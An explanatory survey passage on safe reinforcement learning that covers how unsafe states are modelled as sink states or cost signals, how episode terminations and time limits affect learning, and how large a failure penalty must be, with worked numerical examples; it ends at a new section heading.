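# Unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning: sink states, cost signals and constraint violations

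## Why an agent that learns by trial needs a definition of unsafe

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by trial and error when some errors do damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to maintain reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". To apply this definition, someone must first specify which outcomes count as damage. Researchers mostly do this by having a harmful state either end the learner's run or produce a cost, a number that the environment reports separately from the reward.

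### States, actions and rewards

The learner, or agent, interacts in discrete steps with its environment, which is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. It then receives a single number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five items: a set S of states, a set A of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018),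 in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat the Markov property as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This matters for safety because, if a robot's state leaves out the temperature of its motor, no label on that state can distinguish a motor about to burn out from a cool one.

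A policy is the agent's rule for acting, and gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward or penalty that arrives ten steps after the first reward counts for about 35 percent of its full amount. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and the environment resets to a starting state after each one.

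Suppose an agent on a river bank can take either a bridge or a road. If it takes the bridge, it collects a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it falls into the water, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. If it takes the road, it always collects 6. No other rewards follow, so discounting has no effect, and the expected returns are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the bridge and 6 for the road. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the bridge.

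Those numbers don't show that the water is unsafe. A locked gate at the far end of the bridge could give the same 0 with the same probability without harming the agent. Having the agent maximise its worst-case return instead of its expected return would not separate the two cases, although it can change which policy is chosen. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example of Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ, while for a second policy both are 310 + 2γ. The first policy is better by one point on expected return, and the second is better by 266 points on worst-case return. At the river, the worst-case criterion would favour the road, since 6 is greater than 0, but it would do so whether the 0 came from the water or the locked gate. It guards against low returns, and whether a low return represents a drowning or a wasted trip depends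 on what the designer put into the reward.

### Harm done while learning

The agent at the river isn't told that the chance of falling is 0.1, so it has to estimate the value of the bridge from experience. The simplest method Sutton and Barto describe is to average the returns that have followed each state or action. This average approaches the true value as the number of visits grows without limit. A hundred trial crossings would give the agent a fair estimate of the danger, but it would fall ten times on average while making them.

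Learning by trial requires exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best on present information but from which the agent learns something new. In ε-greedy action selection, a common method, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Another method, R-max, treats unexplored actions optimistically. Most exploration methods do not account for the risk of actions, as García and Fernández point out, and random exploration can damage or injure the agent or things around it.

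A small experiment in the textbook section *Q-learning* shows that an agent can learn the optimal route and still keep falling off a cliff during training. The agent walks across a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff between them. Each step brings a reward of −1, except that a step off the cliff brings −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, both of which choose a random action with probability ε = 0.1. Q-learning estimates the values of the best possible policy, whatever the agent does during training. It learns the optimal route, which runs right along the edge, so random actions sometimes take the agent off the cliff. Sarsa estimates the values of the policy that the agent actually follows, including its random actions, and learns a longer route away from the edge.

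With ε = 0.1 and exploratory moves chosen at random from all four, an agent beside the cliff steps off with probability 0.025 at each step, so its chance of a fall in ten such steps is about 22 percent. Q-learning therefore performs worse during training, even though its estimates identify the better route. If the experimenter reduced ε gradually, both algorithms would converge to the same optimal policy, and evaluating the finished policies would not reveal the falls that happened during training.

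In a simulated grid world, a fall subtracts 100 points and the agent starts over. Mistakes in the real world can have much worse consequences, which is why *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as an open problem, though arguably the most studied one on its list. A robot helicopter may hit the ground or damage property. A badly chosen action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state that it cannot leave, and improving the policy afterwards does not undo the damage. Amodei and colleagues also warned that more sophisticated exploration, which follows one coherent plan over a long stretch, might do more harm than random actions. They were hopeful, however, because a little prior knowledge often helps a great deal. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a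 tiger.

Engineers often use a cruder method, such as programming a helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues grant that such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time, but they doubt that anyone could write a rule against every failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Even the helicopter's rule relies on a definition of unsafe, "too close to the ground", which someone wrote by hand for one danger. The more general approaches that they discuss also need a definition. An agent can explore freely inside a region that its designers know to be safe, but someone must first define that region. An agent can also ask a person to check its risky actions, but there may be too many to check or too little time for each, and the agent must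 still judge which actions are risky enough to ask about.

Definitions of safe reinforcement learning differ on whether the agent must be safe during training. The "and/or" in the 2015 definition leaves the question open. Kushwaha and colleagues require an agent to satisfy its constraints in both training and deployment. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, say that safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, while safe reinforcement learning in general requires only a safe final policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow an agent to perform poorly early in training but not to have a single unsafe episode. They add up, over all episodes, how far the expected return falls short of the best achievable, and tolerate a shortfall, but they require the safety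 constraint to hold in each episode separately.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction matters much less where a faithful simulator or a very large stock of recorded data exists. The agent then fails in the virtual environment, where failure does no harm, and only the finished policy is used in the real world. The helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition worked this way, with agents scored on their performance after the learning phase. But perfect simulators are rare for robots and road traffic, and a policy trained in one still encounters unfamiliar situations if it keeps learning in the real world.

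Learning safely from scratch in the real world looks nearly impossible. Yang and colleagues reason that an agent without a model of the environment can discover an unsafe transition only by trying it. Recent methods therefore start with prior knowledge. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, begins with a cautious policy derived from old data or a simulator. As the agent explores, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come under the cautious policy. When the sum reaches the allowed budget, it switches to that policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every episode with high probability, under assumptions about the noise, the smoothness of the environment and the soundness of the cautious policy.

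Yang and colleagues instead let the agent explore a larger set of state-action pairs as its data improve. Both methods have to learn how the environment behaves, but they take the definition of unsafe as given. SOOPER needs a cost function and a budget, and the method of Yang and colleagues needs a function whose sign separates permitted states from forbidden ones.

### A working convention

In pole-balancing, an old textbook task, the designer has room to choose both what counts as failure and how to model it. A cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a failure when the pole tips past an angle set by the designer or the cart runs off the track. The chapter models failure in two ways. In one, each attempt is an episode that ends at failure, and the agent earns +1 for every step without a failure. In the other, each failure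 brings a reward of −1, and the task continues after the pole is returned to vertical. In both, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) call the states an agent should avoid "unsafe", whether or not the failure ends the episode. In an MDP, these are sink states, which the agent cannot leave. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), which adds a cost signal and a limit on the total cost, they are the states that incur a cost. Following common practice, the authors assume that either the end of an episode or the cost signal identifies an unsafe state. They use "failure" and "constraint violation" interchangeably to mean an event in which the agent violates a constraint.

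The convention lets Mani and colleagues use one method on tasks with little in common. A simulated robot hand must turn a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen is a failure. A simulated car must drive through traffic, where each collision incurs a cost and the cost limit is 1. Two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark have a cost limit of 10. In both, the agent incurs costs in hazardous regions, and in one it also incurs them for pressing the wrong button. Mani and colleagues expect some violations in all of these tasks, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies or values, can rarely guarantee that an agent never tries a constraint-breaking policy during training. They therefore consider both the violations that accumulate during training and those expected from the final policy.

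Each part of the convention involves an implicit choice. Someone has to write the cost function, for example, and the one in Mani and colleagues' formal definition gives every state either 0 or 1, so a scraped bumper and a head-on crash would count the same. They concede that they leave out degrees of safety, and that most methods in the field struggle to capture the nuances of harm in real settings.

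Someone also has to set the limit, and what counts as a failure depends on it. Dropping the pen once is a failure, but an agent in Safety Gym can pass through a hazardous region and stay within its limit of 10. A plain MDP has no stated constraint, so calling something a failure there assumes an unwritten rule that the agent must never enter the sink state.

The end of an episode also doesn't show, by itself, whether the agent did something unsafe. Mani and colleagues use a grid world called Island Navigation, in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. An episode ends when the agent enters the water, reaches the goal, or has taken 100 steps.

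## Unsafe states as sink states that end the episode

An episode of Island Navigation can end in three ways, of which only stepping into the water is unsafe. An MDP as defined so far never ends, because its transition probabilities give a next state for every state and action. Researchers therefore model an ending as a state that the agent enters and never leaves.

### A state with no way out

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on learning from an expert's demonstrations, describe such a sink state, or absorbing state, by two conditions. Call the state z. For every action a,

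P(z | z, a) = 1 and r(z, a) = 0

Once the agent enters the sink state z, it stays there whatever it does and receives no more reward, so the value of z is 0 under every policy. The return is defined as an infinite sum, but every term after the episode ends is zero, so the same formula covers tasks that end and tasks that never do. During training, a program then moves the agent back to a starting state. This restart is not a transition in the MDP, so rewards from the next episode do not count towards the return of the previous one.

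Only the first condition makes the state a trap. The zero reward is a convention, but it affects behaviour. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model the death of an idealised agent in two ways. Either the environment stops sending observations and rewards, or the agent enters a state that returns the same observation and a reward of 0 forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in both models. A designer who stops the simulation at a crash and writes no reward for it has therefore given the crash a value of 0.

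### Error states, harmless endings and risk

A sink state can be dangerous or harmless. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, divide terminal states into error states (Φ), which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and harmless ones (Γ). The agent's control ends in both. In one of their examples, a chemical plant may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the return to reflect the cost of an explosion as well, for instance when human lives are affected, so they measure the danger separately, as a probability.

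The risk of a state s under a policy π, written ρ(s), is the probability that an agent which starts in s and follows π ends in an error state. For a policy that picks one action π(s) in each state, three rules determine it:

- ρ(s) = 1 if s is in Φ
- ρ(s) = 0 if s is in Γ
- ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ρ(s′) in every other state, where the sum runs over all next states s′

The third rule sets the risk of a state to the expected risk of the next one. A small MDP from *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) illustrates the calculation. It has a failure state X, a goal G and two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂. In s₁ the agent can choose to go left, towards X, or right, towards s₂. In a worked case from the paper, p = 0.7, so the agent moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with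 probability 0.3. In s₂ the agent has no choice, and it reaches G with probability 0.3 or returns to s₁ with probability 0.7.

If the agent always goes left, ρ(s₁) = 0.7 + 0.3 ρ(s₂) and ρ(s₂) = 0.7 ρ(s₁), so ρ(s₁) = 0.7 / 0.79, or about 0.89. If it always goes right, ρ(s₁) = 0.3 + 0.7 ρ(s₂), and the risk is about 0.59. Neither policy is safe in the ordinary sense, but always going left is riskier.

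The recursion has no discount factor. Lee and colleagues insist on this for safety because, with γ = 0.99, a policy certain to crash after 100 steps would appear to have only a 37 percent risk.

An agent that circles forever without reaching an ending has a risk of 0, but any constant would satisfy the third rule on the states in its loop. A program can find the correct value by setting the risk of all ordinary states to 0 at the start and then applying the rules repeatedly. The circling agent never reaches a goal either, so low risk does not guarantee success. Geibel and Wysotzki mention earlier work that defines safety as the probability of reaching a goal, which equals one minus the risk only if every episode ends in a goal or an error state.

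Risk in this sense has little to do with how much returns vary. In the grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki test, all policies have the same worst-case outcome, and a policy that runs to the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance of returns than one that runs to the goals as fast as possible. A method based only on the variance or the worst case of the return would miss the difference in risk. Geibel and Wysotzki maximise the value of the policy while keeping its risk below a user-chosen threshold ω. In the earlier river example, the bridge has a risk of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 would force the agent onto the road even though the bridge has the higher expected return.

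García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two sets and define them by damage. An error state ends the agent's control with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it, and a non-error terminal state ends it normally. In their four test tasks, they try to minimise car crashes, helicopter crashes, falls of a balanced pole and company bankruptcies. The designer still has to decide what counts as damage, because a pole that falls in a simulation injures nobody.

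*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model, which merges everything outside a safe set of allowable states into a single termination state K. A robot enters K the first time it leaves the safe set and stays there regardless of what it does afterwards. The model has no reward and, like the 0-or-1 cost function of Mani and colleagues, does not distinguish between kinds of failure.

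When an episode can end only in failure, the probability of having failed can only rise with time. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step has a 63 percent chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and it eventually fails with certainty. Its risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki define it, is therefore 1 from every starting state, which is correct but useless for comparing states. Jang and colleagues make the same objection to infinite-horizon safety probabilities and look instead at how quickly the chance of survival shrinks as the number of steps grows.

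### How software reports an ending

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an episode in a typical environment ends when the agent reaches a goal, fails or uses up a fixed number of steps. The learning program receives a flag, not the sets Φ and Γ. Before version 0.26, the software library OpenAI Gym signalled every kind of ending with one flag, "done". Since then, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated".

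The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation in *Handling Time Limits*. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a terminal state that is part of the environment's definition, such as success, failure or a robot falling down. It is truncated when something outside the MDP stops it, usually a limit on the number of steps. The last state of a truncated episode is not a sink, because the agent could have moved on from it.

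Neither flag labels a state unsafe. The table applies the foundation's definitions to five endings.

| Ending | Flag | Error state? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches its goal | terminated | No |
| A robot falls down | terminated | Yes, if the fall does damage |
| Time runs out in a task that has a time limit by nature | terminated | No |
| Time runs out because of a limit added for training | truncated | No |
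| A robot leaves the permitted area | truncated | Depends on what lies outside |

The last row matters most for safety. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as a truncation because it considers the boundary a physical restriction, not part of the task. But if there is a staircase beyond the boundary, the designer will probably want to treat leaving the area as a failure. The flags only show whether the agent could have continued in the model, so a safety label needs another source, such as a record of why the episode stopped.

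If the time limit is part of the task, as in the third row, the agent must be able to observe how much time remains. Otherwise, a situation with a minute left can look the same to the agent as one with a second left but have a different future, so the Markov property fails.

### What goes wrong when a time limit counts as a sink

The distinction affects learning because many algorithms do not wait for the full return. After each step they move their estimate of the current state's value towards a target,

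y = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the present estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is known as bootstrapping. If s′ is a sink, its value is 0 and the target is just r. *ReBound* (2026), which deals with agile driving, gives the standard version for collisions: the program multiplies the estimated future by 1 − c, where c is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. Everything after the crash then drops out of the target.

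When an episode stops at a time limit, the program should still include the value of future rewards in the learning target. Suppose an agent earns +1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the agent could continue forever. Every state then has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. If the program treats the time limit as a sink, the target for the last step is 1, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. In another episode, the agent may reach the same state before the time limit and get a target of 100. Its estimate settles between the two, depending on how often the time limit falls in that state.

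Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed the effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and an episode stops after three steps. An agent that treats the limit as a sink, and can't see the remaining time, learns to head for the nearest goal even when it has too little time to get there. An agent that bootstraps at the limit learns to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. They found the same on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, where the agent with bootstrapping trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

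The mistake was common. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that it searched for tutorials on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, in July 2022 and found that only one of the top four handled time limits correctly. The old "done" flag showed only that the environment needed a restart, and many programmers did not know that the cause was available elsewhere, which the foundation blames on missing documentation. Recent work, such as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes it as standard practice to bootstrap at time limits but not at true terminal states.

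Time limits that are part of the task also create a safety problem. Pardo and colleagues trained some agents to do as well as possible within a fixed period, with the remaining time as an input. The Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in what they call a photo finish. This gained distance, but the agent would have fallen if the simulation had continued. They also describe a task in which an agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1 but then loses 1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, before any penalty can apply. In both cases, the agent does best by acting in a way that would cause harm after the limit. That's acceptable in a game that has ended, but a real robot would still fall.

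The opposite mistake is to record a crash as a truncation. The learner then adds the estimated value of continuing after the crash, so the only penalty for crashing is whatever the designer has written into the reward.

### Rewards and punishments hidden in an ending

When an episode ends, the agent receives a value of 0 instead of the rewards it would have collected. This is a loss if those rewards are positive and a gain if they are negative. With a reward of +1 per step and a discount of 0.99, an agent that enters a sink state loses up to 100. Designers often use −1 per step to make an agent finish quickly, and in that case entering a sink lets the agent avoid a return as low as −100.

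In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because it raises every policy's return by c / (1 − γ). If the episode ends after T steps, the return rises by c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ), which depends on T, so a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes.

Martin and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that knows its environment exactly. If no reward is negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range down to between −1 and 0 is enough to make a self-preserving agent suicidal.

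In the MDP of Lee and colleagues, the agent has the same incentive to fail, although failure is not certain. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the discount is 0.95. From s₁, always going left, towards the failure state X, has an expected return of about −1.6, against about −3.0 for always going right. An agent that only maximises return therefore goes left, with an 89 percent risk of failure, rather than right, with a 59 percent risk, because failing is the quickest way to stop the negative rewards. Their agent also has a limit on its risk, without which it would head for X to maximise its return.

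In imitation learning, where the algorithm infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, the reward formula can determine the sign of the rewards without anyone choosing it. Kostrikov and colleagues found that one common formula never gives negative rewards, so it rewards the agent simply for staying in the episode. In their example, an expert walks through two states to a goal. A detour back to the start is worse than the direct route only if the reward for the first step is below about 2 percent of the reward for the last one. Under the formula it is about 63 percent, so the agent does better by taking the detour. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which can make agents end episodes early.

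*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias. Both can make an algorithm look better than it is. In a task where the goal is to stay upright, an agent with survival bias will do well even if it has learned little from the expert. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes a pair of test tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a terminal state. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one and badly on the other. To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues learn the sink state's reward from the expert's data instead of setting it to zero.

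In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) clearly show that ending an episode can by itself change behaviour. They fine-tune an existing policy with emergency stops, which a supervisor triggers when something bad happens. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, they set the added reward for a stop to zero, so fine-tuning should have led back to the existing policy. But when each stop was recorded as a termination, the new policy still learned to avoid stops, and its landing success rate fell sharply. They now record stops as truncations and give a reward of −1 for each, so a stop carries only the penalty they chose, with no hidden penalty from termination.

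Designers who want the end of an episode to deter unsafe behavior can keep rewards from going negative. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged robot with an arm in a simulated lunar landscape. When the robot breaks a limit, the training method turns the violation into a chance that the episode ends. They show that this method shrinks ordinary penalties, such as one for using too much power, exactly when the robot breaks a limit. They therefore rewrite every such penalty as a bounded reward that never drops below zero.

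When rewards are non-negative, an ending is unattractive only if the agent could have earned more by continuing. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) goes further and argues that a reward of 0 at an undesirable ending gives the agent no information for avoiding it. This is true of the final reward alone, but too strong as a claim about learning, because the agent's estimates also reflect the later rewards it misses. The deterrent is weak if few such rewards remain, as for the Hopper agent at the end of its run.

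The deterrent is also weak if the harm is unlikely. At the river, no reward is negative, and an agent that falls into the water forfeits the 10 it would have collected on the far side. But the chance of falling is only 10 percent, so the expected loss is 1, and the bridge is still worth 9, compared with 6 for the road. The agent would prefer the road only if the chance of falling rose above 40 percent. Martin and colleagues' result doesn't apply here because it covers only certain death. To keep the agent off the bridge when the chance of falling is 10 percent, the designer has to limit the risk directly or add a penalty for falling on top of the lost reward.

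## How large the penalty for a sink state must be

If the designer of the river task subtracts a penalty p whenever the agent falls into the water, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × p, or 9 − 0.1p, while the road is still worth 6. The two are equal at p = 30, so the agent prefers the road only if the penalty exceeds 30. The agent would still take the bridge if the designer set the penalty at 10 to match the reward for crossing.

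### What the threshold depends on

The threshold depends on the rewards for both routes. If the reward for taking the road were 3 instead of 6, the penalty would have to exceed 60. If the reward for a successful crossing were 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 840.

The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities. If the chance of falling is q, the bridge is worth 10(1 − q) − qp, and the threshold is 4/q − 10. That gives 30 for a chance of 1 in 10, 390 for 1 in 100 and 3,990 for 1 in 1,000. The agent weighs the penalty by its probability, so a rarer accident needs a larger penalty to have the same effect. This makes the penalty hard to set, because the designer may have a fair idea of how bad a fall would be but usually doesn't know how likely it is.

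The small MDP of Lee and colleagues shows another way the dynamics affect the required penalty. In it, the agent heads for the failure state X to stop its losses. If entering X incurs an extra penalty p, heading for the other state, s₂, becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 4.3. If the chance of reaching the goal from s₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the safer direction would involve a longer run of losses, and the threshold would rise to about 9.4.

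A penalty can make the agent prefer the least risky policy available, but in this MDP even that policy has a 59 percent risk of failure. Raising the penalty to a million would not reduce the risk below that.

### A bound for deterministic environments

In both examples, someone who knows the whole environment can calculate the threshold directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty from much less information. It assumes a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has exactly one outcome. The engineer lists the states that count as safety violations, and these become sink states with a reward of −C at every step instead of the usual 0.

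An agent can reach a state that isn't listed as unsafe but from which it can't avoid a violation. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. In their example, a car is so close to a pedestrian, and so fast, that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They don't ask the engineer to list irrecoverable states, since that would require knowledge of the dynamics. They assume that a violation follows within some number of steps H after an unsafe action, whatever the agent does next. For the car, H is at most the time it needs to brake to a standstill.

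The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest rewards for ordinary steps. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps, and then it receives −C forever:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever, and if it does so it collects at least r_min at every step:

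r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be better if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

A penalty of C at every step forever has the same discounted value as a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) on entry. The table gives both penalties for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount γ | Steps to violation H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
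|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

With γ = 0.99 and the sink state ten steps away, C can be small because the agent receives the penalty at every step once it enters that state. In the last row, γ = 0.9 and the sink state is 100 steps away. The penalty is then discounted to less than 1/37,000 of its full amount, so it must be very large to outweigh a few early rewards.

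Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, changes the bound on C. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 111. About 100 of this only offsets what the agent could gain by ending a long run of −1 rewards. A penalty that works can therefore fail after a designer subtracts a constant from every reward.

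The bound assumes the worst case, with the largest possible reward on the way to the violation and the smallest possible reward on the safe path, so a much smaller penalty may be enough in a real task. But calculating it requires only the range of rewards, the discount and an upper limit on H. *Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization*, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues build on the bound, recalculates C after each episode from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated walking or running robots and removed the usual bonus for staying upright from three of the tasks, so that the reward wouldn't already favour safety. They report performance comparable to that of several other safe methods, with far fewer violations.

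The inequality guarantees safety if the agent knows the exact value of each action, which requires knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend the proof to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided that the set always contains the true one. The agent then assumes the worst outcome in the set. In the experiments, however, they averaged over several models, because assuming the worst made the agent too conservative and hampered exploration. They also had to choose how many steps to simulate without knowing the true H. They used 10, which worked slightly better than 5. A longer simulation would cover accidents that develop more slowly, but it would also accumulate more error.

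*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, uses a similar comparison to find how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be to fall below that of a safe one. The same threshold applies to actions that the recorded data cover poorly, whose values an algorithm can easily overestimate.

### Any larger penalty also works, in theory

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask whether a penalty can keep the agent safe without otherwise distorting the task. Their setting is again deterministic, but the penalty applies once, when the agent fails. They prove that a finite threshold p* always exists. If the penalty is above p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns the highest return of any safe policy.

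The proof assumes an upper limit T on the time that can pass between entering a state from which failure is inevitable and the failure itself. For discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) + d/γ − V] / γᵀ

Here R is the largest reward available in the states from which failure is inevitable, and V is the lowest value, under the best safe policy, of any state from which the agent can still stay safe. The term d is the largest reward for an action that leaves those safe states or is taken outside them, minus the smallest reward for an action that leads into them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the least favourable values are R = 1, d = 1 and V = 0, which give a threshold of about 13 for T = 10 and 177 for T = 100. These figures are close to the single penalties in the table, and differ only because the two papers count steps differently.

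Raising the penalty further above p* doesn't change the best policy. An agent that starts in a safe state and acts optimally never incurs the penalty, so its size doesn't affect the agent's return. This matters because designers can rarely calculate p*. They would need to know which states already make failure unavoidable, and those are hard to find even with a good model. Massiani and colleagues therefore offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises the threshold. The strongest factor is the time to failure relative to the agent's planning horizon, and the threshold depends on it exponentially.

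The result doesn't hold for tasks where the designer accepts some risk. Suppose the designer at the river tolerates a 5 percent chance of falling, and the agent may choose its route at random. The best policy then takes the bridge half the time, for an expected return of 7.5. No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. Below 30 the agent always takes the bridge, and above 30 it always takes the road. At exactly 30, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the agent could still always take the bridge. Massiani and colleagues give a similar two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to such tasks, even when a constrained method tunes the penalty automatically as a Lagrange multiplier.

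### The Minmax penalty

Every crossing of the bridge at the river carries some danger, and a designer may want the agent to take the safest route whatever rewards the task offers. In *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that achieves this. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe ending, so the definition also applies where some risk is unavoidable, as in Lee and colleagues' environment.

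The motivation for the Minmax penalty comes from a chain-walk MDP, a simple test problem used to measure the optimal policy's failure rate and the time needed to learn it across a range of penalties. If the penalty is too small, the resulting policy may be unsafe, and if it is too large, learning may take longer. The Minmax penalty is meant to avoid both problems.

It depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, measures how long an episode can last in expectation before it reaches an ending. The controllability, C, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. It is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending, leaving aside changes that make no difference. (This C has nothing to do with the per-step penalty of Thomas and colleagues.) An early version of the work, from 2023, combined them in a formula for the reward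 at an unsafe ending:

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards. An agent that takes the less safe of two policies can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward, but its chance of incurring the penalty rises by at least C. If the penalty times C exceeds the possible gain, the less safe policy can't be worthwhile. The required penalty is larger when episodes are long, because there is more reward to gain, and when controllability is low, because the less safe policy incurs the penalty only slightly more often.

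At the river, an episode lasts one step, so D = 1. The bridge has a 90 percent chance of a safe ending and the road 100 percent, so C = 0.1. Task rewards run from 0 to 10, and the formula gives (0 − 10) × 1 / 0.1 = −100, so the penalty is 100. This is enough, since it lowers the value of the bridge to −1, while the value of the road is at least 0.

Theorem 1 of the 2023 version is stronger. Part (i) states that any penalty larger than the formula's makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards, and part (ii) states that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe for all task rewards. The river example is a counterexample to part (ii). With a penalty of 50, half the supposed minimum, taking the bridge has a value of 4 and taking the road has a value of 6, so the safe policy is already optimal.

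The formula gives a sufficient penalty for this river, but not the smallest one, even if part (ii) is read as a claim about only the least favourable rewards. In the least favourable case, the road gives no reward and the bridge is worth 9 − 0.1p, so the threshold is 90. A penalty of 95 would therefore make the road optimal for every set of task rewards between 0 and 10, even though it is below 100.

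In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues no longer treat the formula as exact. They prove only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound, both of which depend on D and C. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large environment. This result is hard to reconcile with the original theorem, because the same work shows how an agent can learn D and C by evaluating policies.

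### Estimating the penalty during training

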